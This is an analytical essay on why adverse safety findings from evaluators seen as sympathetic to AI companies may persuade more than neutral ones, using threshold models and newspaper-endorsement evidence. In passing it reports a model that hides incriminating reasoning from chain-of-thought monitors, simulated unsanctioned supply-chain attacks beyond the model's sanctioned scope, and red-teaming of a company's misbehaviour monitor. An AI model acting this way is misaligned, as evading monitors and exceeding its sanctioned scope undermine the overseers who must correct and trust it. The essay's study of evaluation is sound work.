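# Why adverse findings from sympathetic evaluators may persuade more than neutral ones

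## The claim and the evaluators it concerns

Companies, governments and outside groups test advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities and unsafe behaviour, and many publish their findings. An evaluator is any person or body, inside or outside the company, that tests an AI system or a company's practices and reports a verdict. Most readers cannot repeat the tests, so they judge a verdict partly by who issued it. People have long thought that reluctant testimony, meaning evidence a source gives against its own interest or known sympathies, deserves extra belief and tends to get it. Applying this idea to AI leads to the claim that the same report of danger convinces people more when it comes from an evaluator friendly to the company than from a neutral one.

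Two reports on the same model illustrate the contrast. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that this was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability on the company's own scale. OpenAI wrote that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without anyone guiding each step. On December 1, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published its own test, which used Zero Energy, a simulated company network its staff had built with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Astra broke into the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber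 safeguards, so the result shows Astra's capability rather than what an ordinary customer could get it to do.

OpenAI and AISI report nearly the same finding, that Astra can attack well-defended systems unaided, but only OpenAI sells the model. A reader who distrusts AI companies may well find OpenAI's report harder to dismiss, since even the maker admits the danger.

The example is flawed because admitting that a model can hack is also a boast about its ability. Curi (2026) points out in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that parts of today's testing practice grew out of efforts to market new models. Another admission in OpenAI's overview is harder to read as advertising because it doesn't describe a selling point. Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought (the written reasoning a model produces on the way to an answer) and less likely to put incriminating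 information there, which makes it harder to monitor.

### The argument in five premises

A sympathetic evaluator is one that people believe leans towards the company it judges, while a neutral evaluator is one that people believe leans neither for nor against the company. An adverse finding is a published verdict that a system or practice is dangerous, deficient or worse than the company claims. A clean verdict is a report that the evaluator found no serious problems.

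1. The audience believes that the evaluator leans towards the company.
2. That leaning raises the evaluator's reporting threshold: the evidence of a problem must be stronger before the evaluator issues an adverse finding.
3. The audience allows for the higher threshold when it reads the verdict.
4. So an adverse finding from this evaluator moves the audience more than the same finding from a neutral one.
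5. The same leaning reduces what the evaluator looks for or reports.

Only the step to premise 4 follows from logic, and only partly. If a friendly evaluator reports a problem only when the evidence is strong, its report is a sign that strong evidence exists. A reader who knows this should give that report more weight than one from an evaluator that reports on weaker evidence, provided the two are otherwise equally good at telling a real problem from a false alarm. This part follows from the rules of probability, which the next section works through.

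The other premises are claims about people and institutions, and they need evidence. An audience may not know that an evaluator has ties to a company. An evaluator with ties may be anxious to look independent and so report problems on weaker evidence than an evaluator without ties would. Readers who know about the evaluator's leaning may still fail to adjust for it correctly. Some will ignore who reported the finding, and others will dismiss a friendly evaluator whatever it reports. Even premise 4 needs testing if it is to describe real audiences as well as ideal ones. Two laboratory studies have directly compared a reluctant source with a neutral one, and neither found that the reluctant source persuaded people more.

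Premise 5 mainly concerns scrutiny, meaning how hard and how freely an evaluator searches for problems. Scrutiny is easy to confuse with the reporting threshold because weak scrutiny and a high threshold both make adverse findings rarer. Suppose an evaluator spends a week with a model and finds three signs that it deceives its users. The reporting threshold determines whether three signs are enough to publish. Scrutiny determines whether the evaluator would have found them at all, which depends on whether it asked for the internal records, ran the awkward tests, and was free to choose its tests. A high threshold gives each published warning more weight, whereas weak scrutiny adds little or no weight (at most, it suggests that the problem was easy to find) and leaves other problems undiscovered. Both make a clean verdict less informative.

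If all five premises hold, a sympathetic evaluator issues fewer warnings, but each one counts for more. Whether the public benefits depends on how many warnings it loses and how much more the remaining ones count, and the premises don't determine either quantity.

### Closeness, persuasion and action

Premises 1 and 3 depend on how close the audience believes the evaluator is to the company, while premises 2 and 5 depend on how close it actually is and how that affects its conduct. The audience can be wrong about this closeness, and the consequences depend on the direction of the error. The best case is an evaluator that looks friendly but searches as hard as a stranger would, because its warnings would sound reluctant and it would miss little. The worst case is an evaluator that looks neutral but leans towards the company, because readers will take its clean verdicts at face value.

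METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, shows how differently people can perceive an evaluator's sympathies. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing safety and benchmarking groups are too closely tied to the top AI companies. Critics have singled out individuals at METR for their ties both to those companies and to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people fear an AI catastrophe. A reader who associates METR with the companies will see its warnings as reluctant, while one who associates it with effective altruism will have expected them.

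Informativeness is how far a verdict should move a rational reader who knows the evaluator's leaning, and persuasiveness is how far it actually moves its audience. The argument from reporting thresholds is about informativeness, and it supports a conclusion about persuasiveness only when combined with premises 1 and 3. A warning from a secretly friendly evaluator may be highly informative but no more persuasive than any other warning, because nobody knows to give it extra weight.

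Persuading people is also different from getting anyone to act. On the day OpenAI put Astra on sale, it announced that the model had reached the company's Critical level. In response to the finding, the company strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions, isolated its internal systems more strictly and extended its monitoring. But it still released the model, and readers alarmed by the announcement had no say in that decision. Henry Papadatos, director of the non-profit SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' public reporting was good but rested only on "their goodwill".

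### Who evaluates AI systems

Government institutes test models on behalf of a state. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes AISI as a research organisation within the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" within the US government. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for abilities that may threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI),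 the name in most documents before the autumn of 2026. Its present name matches an executive order, described in Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026), that tells the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is the non-profit that appears most often below. It says its purpose is to find out whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them, and it is funded mainly by donations. In some of its work, METR assesses companies more than models. It has published an outside review of a 2025 report by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's own AI. METR's *Why donate?* also lists a pilot assessment of the danger that AI agents inside the companies go rogue, in which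 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

Paid contractors such as Booz Allen, a defence and technology company, evaluate systems for clients. Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained to Curi that many existing evaluations take a "performance-only view" and leave out things like how often a model writes insecure code.

The evaluators closest to a company are its red team, employees who play the attacker against its models. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI ran its own automated attacks to check that the model resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders are right to be sceptical when companies end up "checking their own homework". They want outside auditors to have deep access to non-public information, in some cases by working on the company's premises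 under strict confidentiality. An outsider who works inside a company in this way, with access to its internal systems and staff, is an embedded evaluator, closer to the company than other outsiders but less close than its red team.

### Pre-deployment testing and system cards

Much of the testing is pre-deployment testing, in which the company gives an evaluator access to a model before its public release, early enough that the results could, at least in principle, lead the company to change the safeguards or delay the release. The US centre does this under voluntary agreements. In 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024, and the government has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's AI plan, according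 to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

AISI tested Astra before its release too. It examined whether the model, asked only to complete a cybersecurity exercise, would attack targets outside the exercise. The testers used a tool called Petri, in which language models simulate the whole scenario, so no real system was at risk. They also turned off the filters that normally block such attacks. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. OpenAI's overview had called Astra "better aligned" than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. The two parties ran different tests, so their statements may both be true of the conditions each examined, but a reader who had only OpenAI's favourable verdict would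 have missed an important result.

The public usually first hears of such results through a system card, the document in which a company describes how it tested a new model and what risks it found. The card for Astra, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), covers topics including training data, jailbreaks, health advice, invented facts, alignment and monitorability. It also has sections on outside tests by AISI and by Apollo Research, another evaluation group. Critics soon cited the card. Transformer, a news site on AI, urged readers to look past the benchmark scores to the card's account of a model that researchers cannot confidently control. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contrasted AISI's finding of "malicious actions" with OpenAI's more flattering figures. That finding is neutral in that AISI ran the tests, but it is also something like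 a confession because OpenAI published it in its own document.

### Four sources of closeness

Money is the most obvious tie. A contractor such as Booz Allen depends on clients for its fees, and Apollo Research holds in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be "fairly compensated for their work". METR has taken no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it accepts large amounts of free model use from the companies.

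Staff ties are harder to refuse. An Anthropic employee recently left the company for METR, and one of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation had ended. These ties arise because, as METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explains, the companies' safety arguments are growing more complex, and judging them takes people who might otherwise work at the companies. People with that knowledge tend to know others at the companies, which makes the evaluator look partial.

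A company has leverage even over an evaluator it does not pay, because the evaluator depends on it for access. METR conducted its early trials with GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. It acknowledged this in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* and asked people not to call those trials audits. Brundage and colleagues write that developers across the field grant access through private contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

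An evaluator can share a company's outlook without being paid by the company or knowing anyone there. When the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI in 2025, it described the new body as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science", and CAISI now has the task of guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. It also assesses foreign rivals' systems, including GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. An adverse finding about an American model would go against the centre's declared sympathies, so the centre could count as a reluctant witness. It could count as an eager one if it reported the same finding about a Chinese model.

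## Why a verdict against an evaluator's leaning carries more information

Premise 4 was that an adverse finding from an evaluator friendly to the company moves a well-informed audience more than the same finding from a neutral one. The clearest derivation comes from research on newspapers. In *Media Bias and Influence*, Chiang and Knight (2009) modelled how much a voter should learn from a newspaper's endorsement of a presidential candidate when the voter knows which party the paper prefers. The newspaper resembles an evaluator because it knows more than its readers and reduces that knowledge to one of two answers. In the AI version of the model, the danger of a system replaces the quality of the Democratic candidate, and the friendly evaluator replaces a Republican-leaning paper, which needs unusually strong evidence before it will endorse a Democrat.

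### The threshold model

Let d be how much more dangerous a system is than readers expected beforehand, with negative values meaning it is less dangerous. Readers do not know d, and their beliefs about it follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ_d². The evaluator does not know d either, but its tests give it a signal, s = d + e, where e is random error with mean zero and variance σ_e².

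Dividing s by its standard deviation, √(σ_d² + σ_e²), gives the standardised signal z. A z of 1 means the evidence of danger is one standard deviation stronger than average. The evaluator issues an adverse finding if z is greater than its reporting threshold, p, and a clean verdict otherwise. The threshold is zero for a neutral evaluator, positive for a sympathetic one and negative for a hostile one.

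A reader who saw z would change their estimate of the danger by k·z, where k = σ_d²/√(σ_d² + σ_e²). k increases with the reader's initial uncertainty and decreases with the noise in the tests. But the reader sees only the verdict, which shows whether the signal fell above or below p, so they must use the average z on that side.

This average depends on two standard functions. φ(p) is the height of the standard bell curve at p, and Φ(p) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of p. The chance of an adverse finding is therefore 1 − Φ(p). The slope of the curve at any point z is −z·φ(z), so adding up z·φ(z) from p upwards gives exactly φ(p). Dividing by the chance of an adverse finding gives the average signal behind one. The reader's estimate of the danger then changes as follows:

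- after an adverse finding, by +k·φ(p)/(1 − Φ(p));
- after a clean verdict, by −k·φ(p)/Φ(p).

| Evaluator | Chance of an adverse finding | Change after an adverse finding | Change after a clean verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile (p = −1) | 84% | +0.29k | −1.53k |
| Neutral (p = 0) | 50% | +0.80k | −0.80k |
| Sympathetic (p = 1) | 16% | +1.53k | −0.29k |
| Very sympathetic (p = 2) | 2% | +2.37k | −0.06k |

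An adverse finding from the sympathetic evaluator at p = 1 moves the reader almost twice as far as one from the neutral evaluator. The sympathetic evaluator's higher threshold for adverse findings means that weaker adverse evidence leads to a clean verdict instead. Its clean verdicts therefore reassure the reader only about a third as much as the neutral evaluator's.

On average, neither evaluator's verdict changes the reader's estimate. The sympathetic evaluator has a 16% chance of raising it by 1.53k and an 84% chance of lowering it by 0.29k, and each chance multiplied by its change is 0.24k. For the neutral evaluator, each product is 0.40k. In general, the product is k·φ(p) in both directions, so the average change is zero at every threshold. This must be true of any rational reader, since someone who expected the verdict to raise their estimate would have raised it already. A leaning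 therefore makes the rare verdict change the estimate more, and the common verdict change it less, than a neutral evaluator's verdict would.

A sympathetic evaluator's verdicts convey less information overall, but more of it is concentrated in the warnings. Counting movement in either direction, the sympathetic evaluator shifts the reader by 0.48k on average and the neutral one by 0.80k, because the neutral evaluator's cutoff is at zero, where the bell curve is highest.

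The derivation assumes that the reader knows p. *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation* (Richard Suen, 2025) shows that readers who are unsure of the leaning, and disagree about it, can draw opposite conclusions from the same report. The derivation also assumes that the evaluator's search effort is fixed, but *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2007) finds that an adviser who disagrees more with the decision-maker has more reason to gather information and discloses less of it.

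The effect also depends on the verdict having only two values. If the evaluator published z, every reader would move by k·z and the threshold would not matter. Chiang and Knight cite an older result by Margaret Bray and David Kreps that fully rational readers can, on average, remove the bias from a report on a continuous scale. A reluctant finding therefore carries extra weight when readers see only the verdict, and that extra weight shrinks as the evaluator publishes more of its evidence. For example, AISI's counts of how often each model broke into its test network are informative even to a reader who doesn't know where AISI sets its threshold.

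### One hundred systems and three decision-makers

How much the trade matters depends on what someone will do with the verdict. Suppose that 20 out of 100 AI systems are dangerous and that everyone knows the proportion but not which systems they are. A neutral evaluator flags 80% of the dangerous systems and 10% of the safe ones. A sympathetic evaluator flags 40% of the dangerous systems and 1% of the safe ones. (The fractions below are averages.)

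| | Neutral evaluator | Sympathetic evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous systems flagged | 16 | 8 |
| Safe systems flagged | 8 | 0.8 |
| Belief in danger after an adverse finding | 67% (16 of 24) | 91% (8 of 8.8) |
| Dangerous systems missed | 4 | 12 |
| Belief in danger after a clean verdict | 5% (4 of 76) | 13% (12 of 91.2) |

These rates fit two evaluators whose tests are about equally good. *Media Bias in the Marketplace* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, 2014) uses a version of the threshold model with two states of the world, here "dangerous" and "safe", and a bell curve of signals around each. Both pairs of rates arise if dangerous systems score about 2.1 standard deviations higher on average than safe ones, and the sympathetic evaluator's threshold is about one standard deviation above the neutral evaluator's. The sympathetic evaluator catches half as many dangerous systems, but its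 warnings are more convincing because it raises only a tenth as many false alarms.

Suppose an official can hold back a system from release and will do so only if the chance of danger is above some threshold. The threshold reflects how bad the official thinks it is to hold back a safe system compared with releasing a dangerous one. An official with a 75% threshold thinks holding back a safe system is three times as bad. An official with a 50% threshold thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, and one with a 10% threshold thinks releasing a dangerous system is nine times as bad.

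| The official acts only above | With the neutral evaluator | With the sympathetic evaluator | Better served by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Releases all 100 systems | Holds back 8 dangerous systems and 0.8 safe ones | Sympathetic |
| 50% | Holds back 16 dangerous systems and 8 safe ones | Holds back 8 dangerous systems and 0.8 safe ones | Neutral, narrowly |
| 10% | Holds back 24 systems and releases 76, of which 4 are dangerous | Holds back all 100 systems | Neutral |

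The official who holds a system back only when the chance of danger is at least 75% never does so because of the neutral evaluator, since even its adverse findings only bring that chance to 67%. The sympathetic evaluator's adverse findings lead the official to hold back 8 dangerous systems that would otherwise have been released.

The official with the 10% level has the opposite problem. Without any evaluation they would hold back every system, because the starting 20% chance of danger is already too high, so they need a clean verdict they can believe. The sympathetic evaluator's clean verdict still leaves a 13% chance of danger, which is above their level. The neutral evaluator's lowers it to 5%, so the official lets through 72 safe systems and 4 dangerous ones.

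At 50%, the two evaluators perform about equally well. The official makes 12 mistakes when relying on the neutral evaluator (releasing 4 dangerous systems and holding back 8 safe ones) and 12.8 when relying on the sympathetic one.

If both evaluators see the same evidence, they disagree about only 15.2 systems, those with evidence strong enough to persuade the neutral evaluator but not the sympathetic one. Eight of these, or 53%, are dangerous. An official who needs less than a 53% chance of danger to act does better with the neutral evaluator, whose adverse findings include these systems. An official who needs a higher chance does better with the sympathetic evaluator, whose adverse findings include only the stronger cases. If the official's threshold is below 5% or above 91%, neither evaluator can change the decision.

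The neutral evaluator could avoid this trade-off by sorting its 24 adverse findings into "severe" and "moderate", with the line between them at the sympathetic evaluator's threshold. By the same arithmetic, a severe finding would then mean a 91% chance of danger, a moderate one 53% and a clean verdict 5%. All three officials would do at least as well with this evaluator as with either of the others. The sympathetic evaluator has an advantage at the 75% level because the neutral evaluator does not report how strong its evidence is.

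The advantage also depends on the form the evaluator's sympathy takes. An evaluator might apply the neutral standard and then withhold a random half of its adverse findings to please the company. It would flag 40% of the dangerous systems and 5% of the safe ones, so it would miss 12 dangerous systems, as many as the sympathetic evaluator does. But an adverse finding from it would still mean a 67% chance of danger, the same as one from the neutral evaluator, so the public would get fewer warnings and the remaining ones would carry no extra weight.

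Gentzkow and colleagues draw the same distinction in general terms. An outlet distorts when it misstates or hides what it knows, and filters when it selects or condenses its material, for example into an endorsement. A truthful report is always at least as informative as a distorted one, whatever the reader wants it for, but filtered reports can't be ranked without knowing the reader's purpose. An outlet that endorses both parties equally often has, in their words, "no special normative status", and neither does a neutral threshold for safety verdicts. Which evaluator is best for an official therefore depends on what the official would do with the verdict.

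### When biased advice is worth more than neutral advice

Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, applied this reasoning to political advice. He assumed only that a decision-maker wants the best result and has to rely on imperfect advice. He showed that under certain reasonable circumstances such a person should seek advice that leans their own way, even if it is no easier to get than neutral advice and has no value in itself.

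Gentzkow and colleagues explain the result in terms of delegation. Advice is worth having only if it can change what someone does. Someone who always follows an adviser's recommendation has in effect handed over the decision. The best adviser is then one who uses the same threshold for acting that the decision-maker would use after seeing all the evidence. An official who is very reluctant to interfere with companies therefore wants an evaluator who is similarly reluctant. Wing Suen (2004), in *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs*, makes the complementary point that a person set on one course gets little use from an adviser with a low threshold for recommending the other. For this reason, the official with the 75% level gets little use from the neutral evaluator.

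*Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) shows the size of the benefit in a simple model. A policymaker is considering a project, which here could be approving an AI system for public use. Its value to her is 4 + x, where 4 is her leaning in favour and x is an unknown equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and 10. Without advice, she goes ahead and expects to gain 4. An adviser who knows x and has no leaning objects whenever x is below zero, and if she follows that advice, she expects to gain 4.5. An adviser who knows x and shares her leaning objects only when x is below −4, and if she follows that advice, she expects to gain 4.9, the most any adviser can offer.

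An adviser who leans strongly against the project, past −2, is no use to her, because such an adviser objects so readily that she should go ahead regardless. Ignoring a warning about AI therefore need not be a sign of prejudice. A minister who favours AI development may be responding correctly if he ignores a campaigner's warning but stops when an evaluator friendly to industry gives the same one.

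Calvert's argument favours biased advice only for people with a matching bias. In the 100-system example, everyone whose threshold for acting is between 5% and 53% does better with the neutral evaluator. This includes most people who think releasing a dangerous system is the worse mistake. The case for sympathetic evaluators is strongest when the person who can stop a release is reluctant to do so.

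Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied Calvert's model to foreign policy and examined three historical decisions. Against the common view that good advisers are neutral, Myers argues that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser alerts a leader to the harm a proposal would do, and that a neutral adviser cannot provide this information in advance. Such advice is especially valuable to leaders who will have to answer for their mistakes. The example supports Myers when advisers give only a recommendation, since the neutral evaluator's "yes" can never take the official past 67%. But a neutral adviser who can also say how bad things look can take the official past that figure, so "cannot" is too strong for advisers who write reports or advise in person.

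Often the decision-maker must convince someone else too. Letterie and Swank add a parliament that must approve the project and leans against it. If the parliament's opposition is mild, the policymaker can keep her like-minded adviser, whose approval is enough to win the vote. As the opposition hardens, she does better with an adviser closer to the parliament's views, even though this adviser is less useful for her own decision. By the same reasoning, a government that wanted to restrict a dangerous AI model but faced an industry-friendly legislature would have a reason to let an industry-friendly evaluator do the testing. The government would learn less from the tests itself, but it would have a better chance of persuading the legislature if the evaluator found a problem.

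A preference for like-minded advice can do harm over time, even when it is rational. Suen points out that such advisers, when they supply only coarse information, tend to confirm existing beliefs, which can polarise opinion. The official with the 75% level hears a clean verdict from the sympathetic evaluator for 91 of every 100 systems. Each clean verdict is weak evidence of safety. The official is still right to consult the evaluator, but would soon overestimate the systems' safety if he or she forgot to discount those verdicts.

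All of these comparisons assume equally competent advisers, but a leader may have to choose between an aligned adviser who knows less and a more biased one who knows more. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) analyse this case in *The Choice of Political Advisors* and find that the leader's best choice can reverse as the informed adviser's bias grows. A leader who starts by consulting both may drop the aligned adviser to keep the informed one truthful, but may replace the informed adviser instead if that bias grows further.

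### A test on newspaper endorsements

The model describes a rational reader, and real readers may be very different. Chiang and Knight tested it on the 2000 and 2004 US presidential elections. In an earlier draft, Knight and Chiang (2008) wrote that, as far as they knew, this was the first test of whether an endorsement's influence depends on the newspaper's bias.

Measuring a newspaper's influence is difficult because people choose papers that share their politics. Readers of a paper that endorses the Democrat would mostly vote Democratic anyway. Chiang and Knight addressed this by using the date of each endorsement. In the months before the 2000 and 2004 elections, the National Annenberg Election Survey had polled hundreds of voters a day, asking whom they would vote for and which newspaper they read most. Chiang and Knight could therefore compare a paper's readers before its endorsement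 with other readers of the same paper afterwards. The sample had 32,014 people, 12% of whom answered after their paper had endorsed a candidate. It covered 166 newspapers in 2000 and 212 in 2004.

Chiang and Knight first estimated how likely each newspaper was to endorse the Democrat, given its owner and how its readers intended to vote before the endorsement. For 2000, the estimate was 90% for the New York Times, 54% for the Washington Post and 17% for the Dallas Morning News. Each probability implies a threshold p, which gives the endorsement's credibility through the formula above, φ(p)/(1 − Φ(p)) for a Democratic endorsement and φ(p)/Φ(p) for a Republican one. Chiang and Knight then estimated how far readers' voting intentions moved towards the endorsed candidate for each unit of credibility, allowing for readers' characteristics, fixed differences between newspapers and day-to-day national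 swings.

The estimate was 2.9 percentage points per unit, with a standard error of 1.3, which is statistically significant at the 95% level. The table shows what this implies for some large papers in 2000.

| Newspaper | Endorsed | Estimated chance of that endorsement | Implied share of readers moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | Gore | 90% | 0.5% |
| Dallas Morning News | Bush | 83% | 0.9% |
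| Washington Post | Gore | 54% | 2.1% |
| Chicago Sun-Times | Bush | 42% | 2.7% |
| Denver Post | Gore | 35% | 3.1% |

Predictable endorsements thus moved less than 1% of readers and surprising ones about 3%. The raw data also show support for the endorsed candidate jumping visibly among a paper's readers in the two weeks around a surprising endorsement, while the change around a predictable one was hard to see.

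The Denver Post's advantage over a neutral source is smaller. The Washington Post, the most neutral of the large papers on this measure, moved 2.1% of its readers, one percentage point less than the Denver Post. Chiang and Knight calculated each figure in the last column by multiplying the paper's credibility by the same 2.9 points, rather than measuring the difference paper by paper. The Denver Post's credibility is 1.06, which gives 3.1. The model's formula therefore fixes how much more a surprising endorsement counts than a neutral one, and the data determine only the overall scale. The surprises were also mild. None of the large papers in their list made an endorsement that had less than a 35% chance, whereas the sympathetic evaluator at p = 1 issues an adverse finding only 16% of the time.

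A sharper test is whether readers discount for bias at all. If they don't, every endorsement should have the same effect, and a newspaper that always backs one party will win votes for it. If they discount fully, credibility should explain the whole effect of an endorsement, and a biased newspaper should win its party no votes on average because the effects cancel out, as they do in the threshold model. Chiang and Knight put both explanations into one regression. The effect of credibility rose to 5.5 points (standard error 2.6), while the effect common to all endorsements was −2.0 points (standard error 1.7), statistically indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that full discounting fits better than none. The estimates are uncertain enough that readers may discount a good deal but not completely.

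Chiang and Knight also considered other explanations for the pattern. One is that readers of a strongly liberal newspaper may barely react to its endorsement of a Democrat because nearly all of them already support the Democrat. This predicts a smaller effect among moderate voters, but when the analysis included only moderates, the effect grew to 5.1 points. Another is that a candidate's visit to a city might win over both the voters and the local newspaper. About 45% of the 69 newspapers they could compare endorsed on the same Sunday before the election in both years, which suggests habit more than a response to events, though Chiang and Knight grant that they cannot completely rule out this second explanation.

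Local trends are a more serious worry. Republican readers may drift towards the Republican candidate as election day approaches, whatever their newspaper publishes. Allowing each newspaper's readers their own trend reduced the effect to 2.3 points, significant only at the looser 90% level. Allowing the relation between credibility and voting to vary from day to day instead gave a larger estimate, 4.6 points, but it was too imprecise to be significant.

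Several other checks were weak:

- Analysed separately, the 2004 election shows a clear effect (4.7 points) and the 2000 election does not (1.5 points, with a standard error of 1.7). The newspaper examples above all come from 2000. With that year's own estimate, the Denver Post would have moved about 1.6% of its readers instead of 3.1%.
- Neither Democratic nor Republican endorsements have a significant effect on their own, though the two effects differ significantly from each other and point in the expected directions.
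- When the estimate of a paper's leaning uses the politics of everyone in its area instead of its own readers, the effect is 2.0 points and not significant.
- A simple measure of surprise based on which party a paper had endorsed since 1960 shows no significant effect across all papers with a record. It shows a strong one among papers with more than five recorded endorsements, where the measure is more reliable but the sample much smaller.

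Almost all the estimates have the predicted sign, and smaller samples and cruder measures naturally give less certain results. Still, Brown University (2011), where Knight worked, announced with more confidence than these checks justify that voters "tend to be sophisticated about endorsements and account for media bias." The study is good evidence that an expected endorsement counts for less than an unexpected one, but much weaker evidence that an unexpected endorsement counts for more than a neutral one. Laboratory studies that compare those two directly provide better evidence on the second point.

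The effect also depended on how closely people followed politics. Among voters who followed it most of the time, each unit of credibility added 5.3 points. Among the rest, slightly more than half of those who answered the question, it added almost nothing, although the difference between the groups is significant only at the 90% level. Chiang and Knight suggest that inattentive voters were less likely to see the endorsement. They may also have been less likely to know what to expect from the newspaper, in which case an endorsement could not have surprised them. If this second explanation is right, the public may not notice when a friendly AI evaluator turns critical, because the ties of any AI evaluator are far less well known than the politics of the New York Times.

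## When the leaning is disputed or the criticism is staged

Readers can adjust for an evaluator's leaning only if they know which way it leans, and people sometimes disagree about that. An evaluator may also choose a verdict to help its own reputation, or have a private reason to want the company to look bad.

### METR's two sets of critics

By September 2026 the companies were turning to METR to investigate incidents. METR had investigated the one involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, and Anthropic had announced that METR would also review incidents at Anthropic, as Fortune (2026) reported. The two complaints Curi reported that month, about METR's ties to the companies and to effective altruism, imply biases in opposite directions.

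The group Torchbearer Community criticizes outside evaluators in general for depending on AI companies for access and sharing staff and a culture with them. The complaint about effective altruism draws on a suspicion that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, voiced in November 2025. According to Fortune (2025), he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network of effective altruist billionaires who pay to manufacture alarm. Anyone who believes this and counts METR as part of the network will expect METR to find danger.

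In October 2026, METR published an adverse finding about OpenAI. One of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to watch for misbehaviour by its own AI, and had found several new weaknesses. A critic who thinks METR protects the companies can most easily explain the publication by supposing that the weaknesses were too serious to leave out. A critic who thinks METR spreads alarm would expect such a finding anyway, and so learns less from it. In the threshold model, if the first critic puts METR's threshold at 1 and the second puts it at −1, the finding should raise the first critic's estimate of the danger by 1.53k and the second's by 0.29k. A clean verdict should reassure the second critic far more than the first.

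A reader who can't decide between the two critics learns less from an adverse finding than one who knows that the evaluator is neutral. Suppose this reader thinks METR is equally likely to be hostile or friendly. The hostile evaluator issues adverse findings 84% of the time and the friendly one 16%, so an adverse finding makes the reader 84% sure that METR is hostile. The reader's estimate of the danger then rises by only 0.48k, compared with 0.80k for a neutral evaluator.

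METR replies that it takes no funding from frontier labs. This answers part of the complaint about companies, but a critic who now thinks METR is neutral as a result should find its warnings less surprising than before. The reply doesn't address effective altruism, and on that point a sceptic can quote METR's own view that humanity could lose control of AI systems more capable than people.

Both complaints can apply to the same person. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI, which suggests sympathy with the company. But she told TIME that she had been one of its most openly critical employees, and that she left partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop AI evaluations.

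It also matters which critics still need persuading. Torchbearer Community complains that no rules would halt a model because of a bad test result, so it hardly needs a surprising METR report to convince it that AI is dangerous. Sacks's supporters do need convincing, but they expect METR to warn of danger. The exception is the White House officials who, by Curi's account, think the existing evaluators are too closely tied to the companies, and who could therefore treat a warning from METR as reluctant testimony.

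### Why people believe an unlikely messenger

Even when everyone agrees on the leaning, a surprising message can have more than one explanation. Cukierman and Tommasi (1998), in *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?*, studied why unlikely politicians sometimes carry out drastic policy changes. Richard Nixon had a long anti-communist record before he opened relations with China, and populist parties have introduced market reforms. A government usually knows better than voters whether circumstances call for such a change. Voters see the proposal and must guess whether circumstances or the government's own preferences prompted it.

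Cukierman and Tommasi (1995) set out the reasoning in an earlier version of the paper. A party's preferred policy is c + ε + γ, where higher numbers are more right-wing. Voters know c, the party's usual position. They don't know ε, a recent shift in the party's own views, or γ, the effect of circumstances on which policy is best. If the party simply proposes what it prefers, a voter who sees proposal x can work out that ε + γ = x − c, but not how much of this is due to each. (The full model also lets the party adjust its proposal to win votes.)

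Suppose ε and γ have equal variance, so the voter attributes half of the surprise to circumstances. A left-wing party with c = −1 and a right-wing party with c = 1 both propose a policy of 3. The left-wing party's proposal is a surprise of 4, so the voter estimates γ at 2. The right-wing party's proposal is a surprise of 2, so the voter estimates γ at 1. The same proposal is therefore better evidence that circumstances require it when it comes from the left-wing party.

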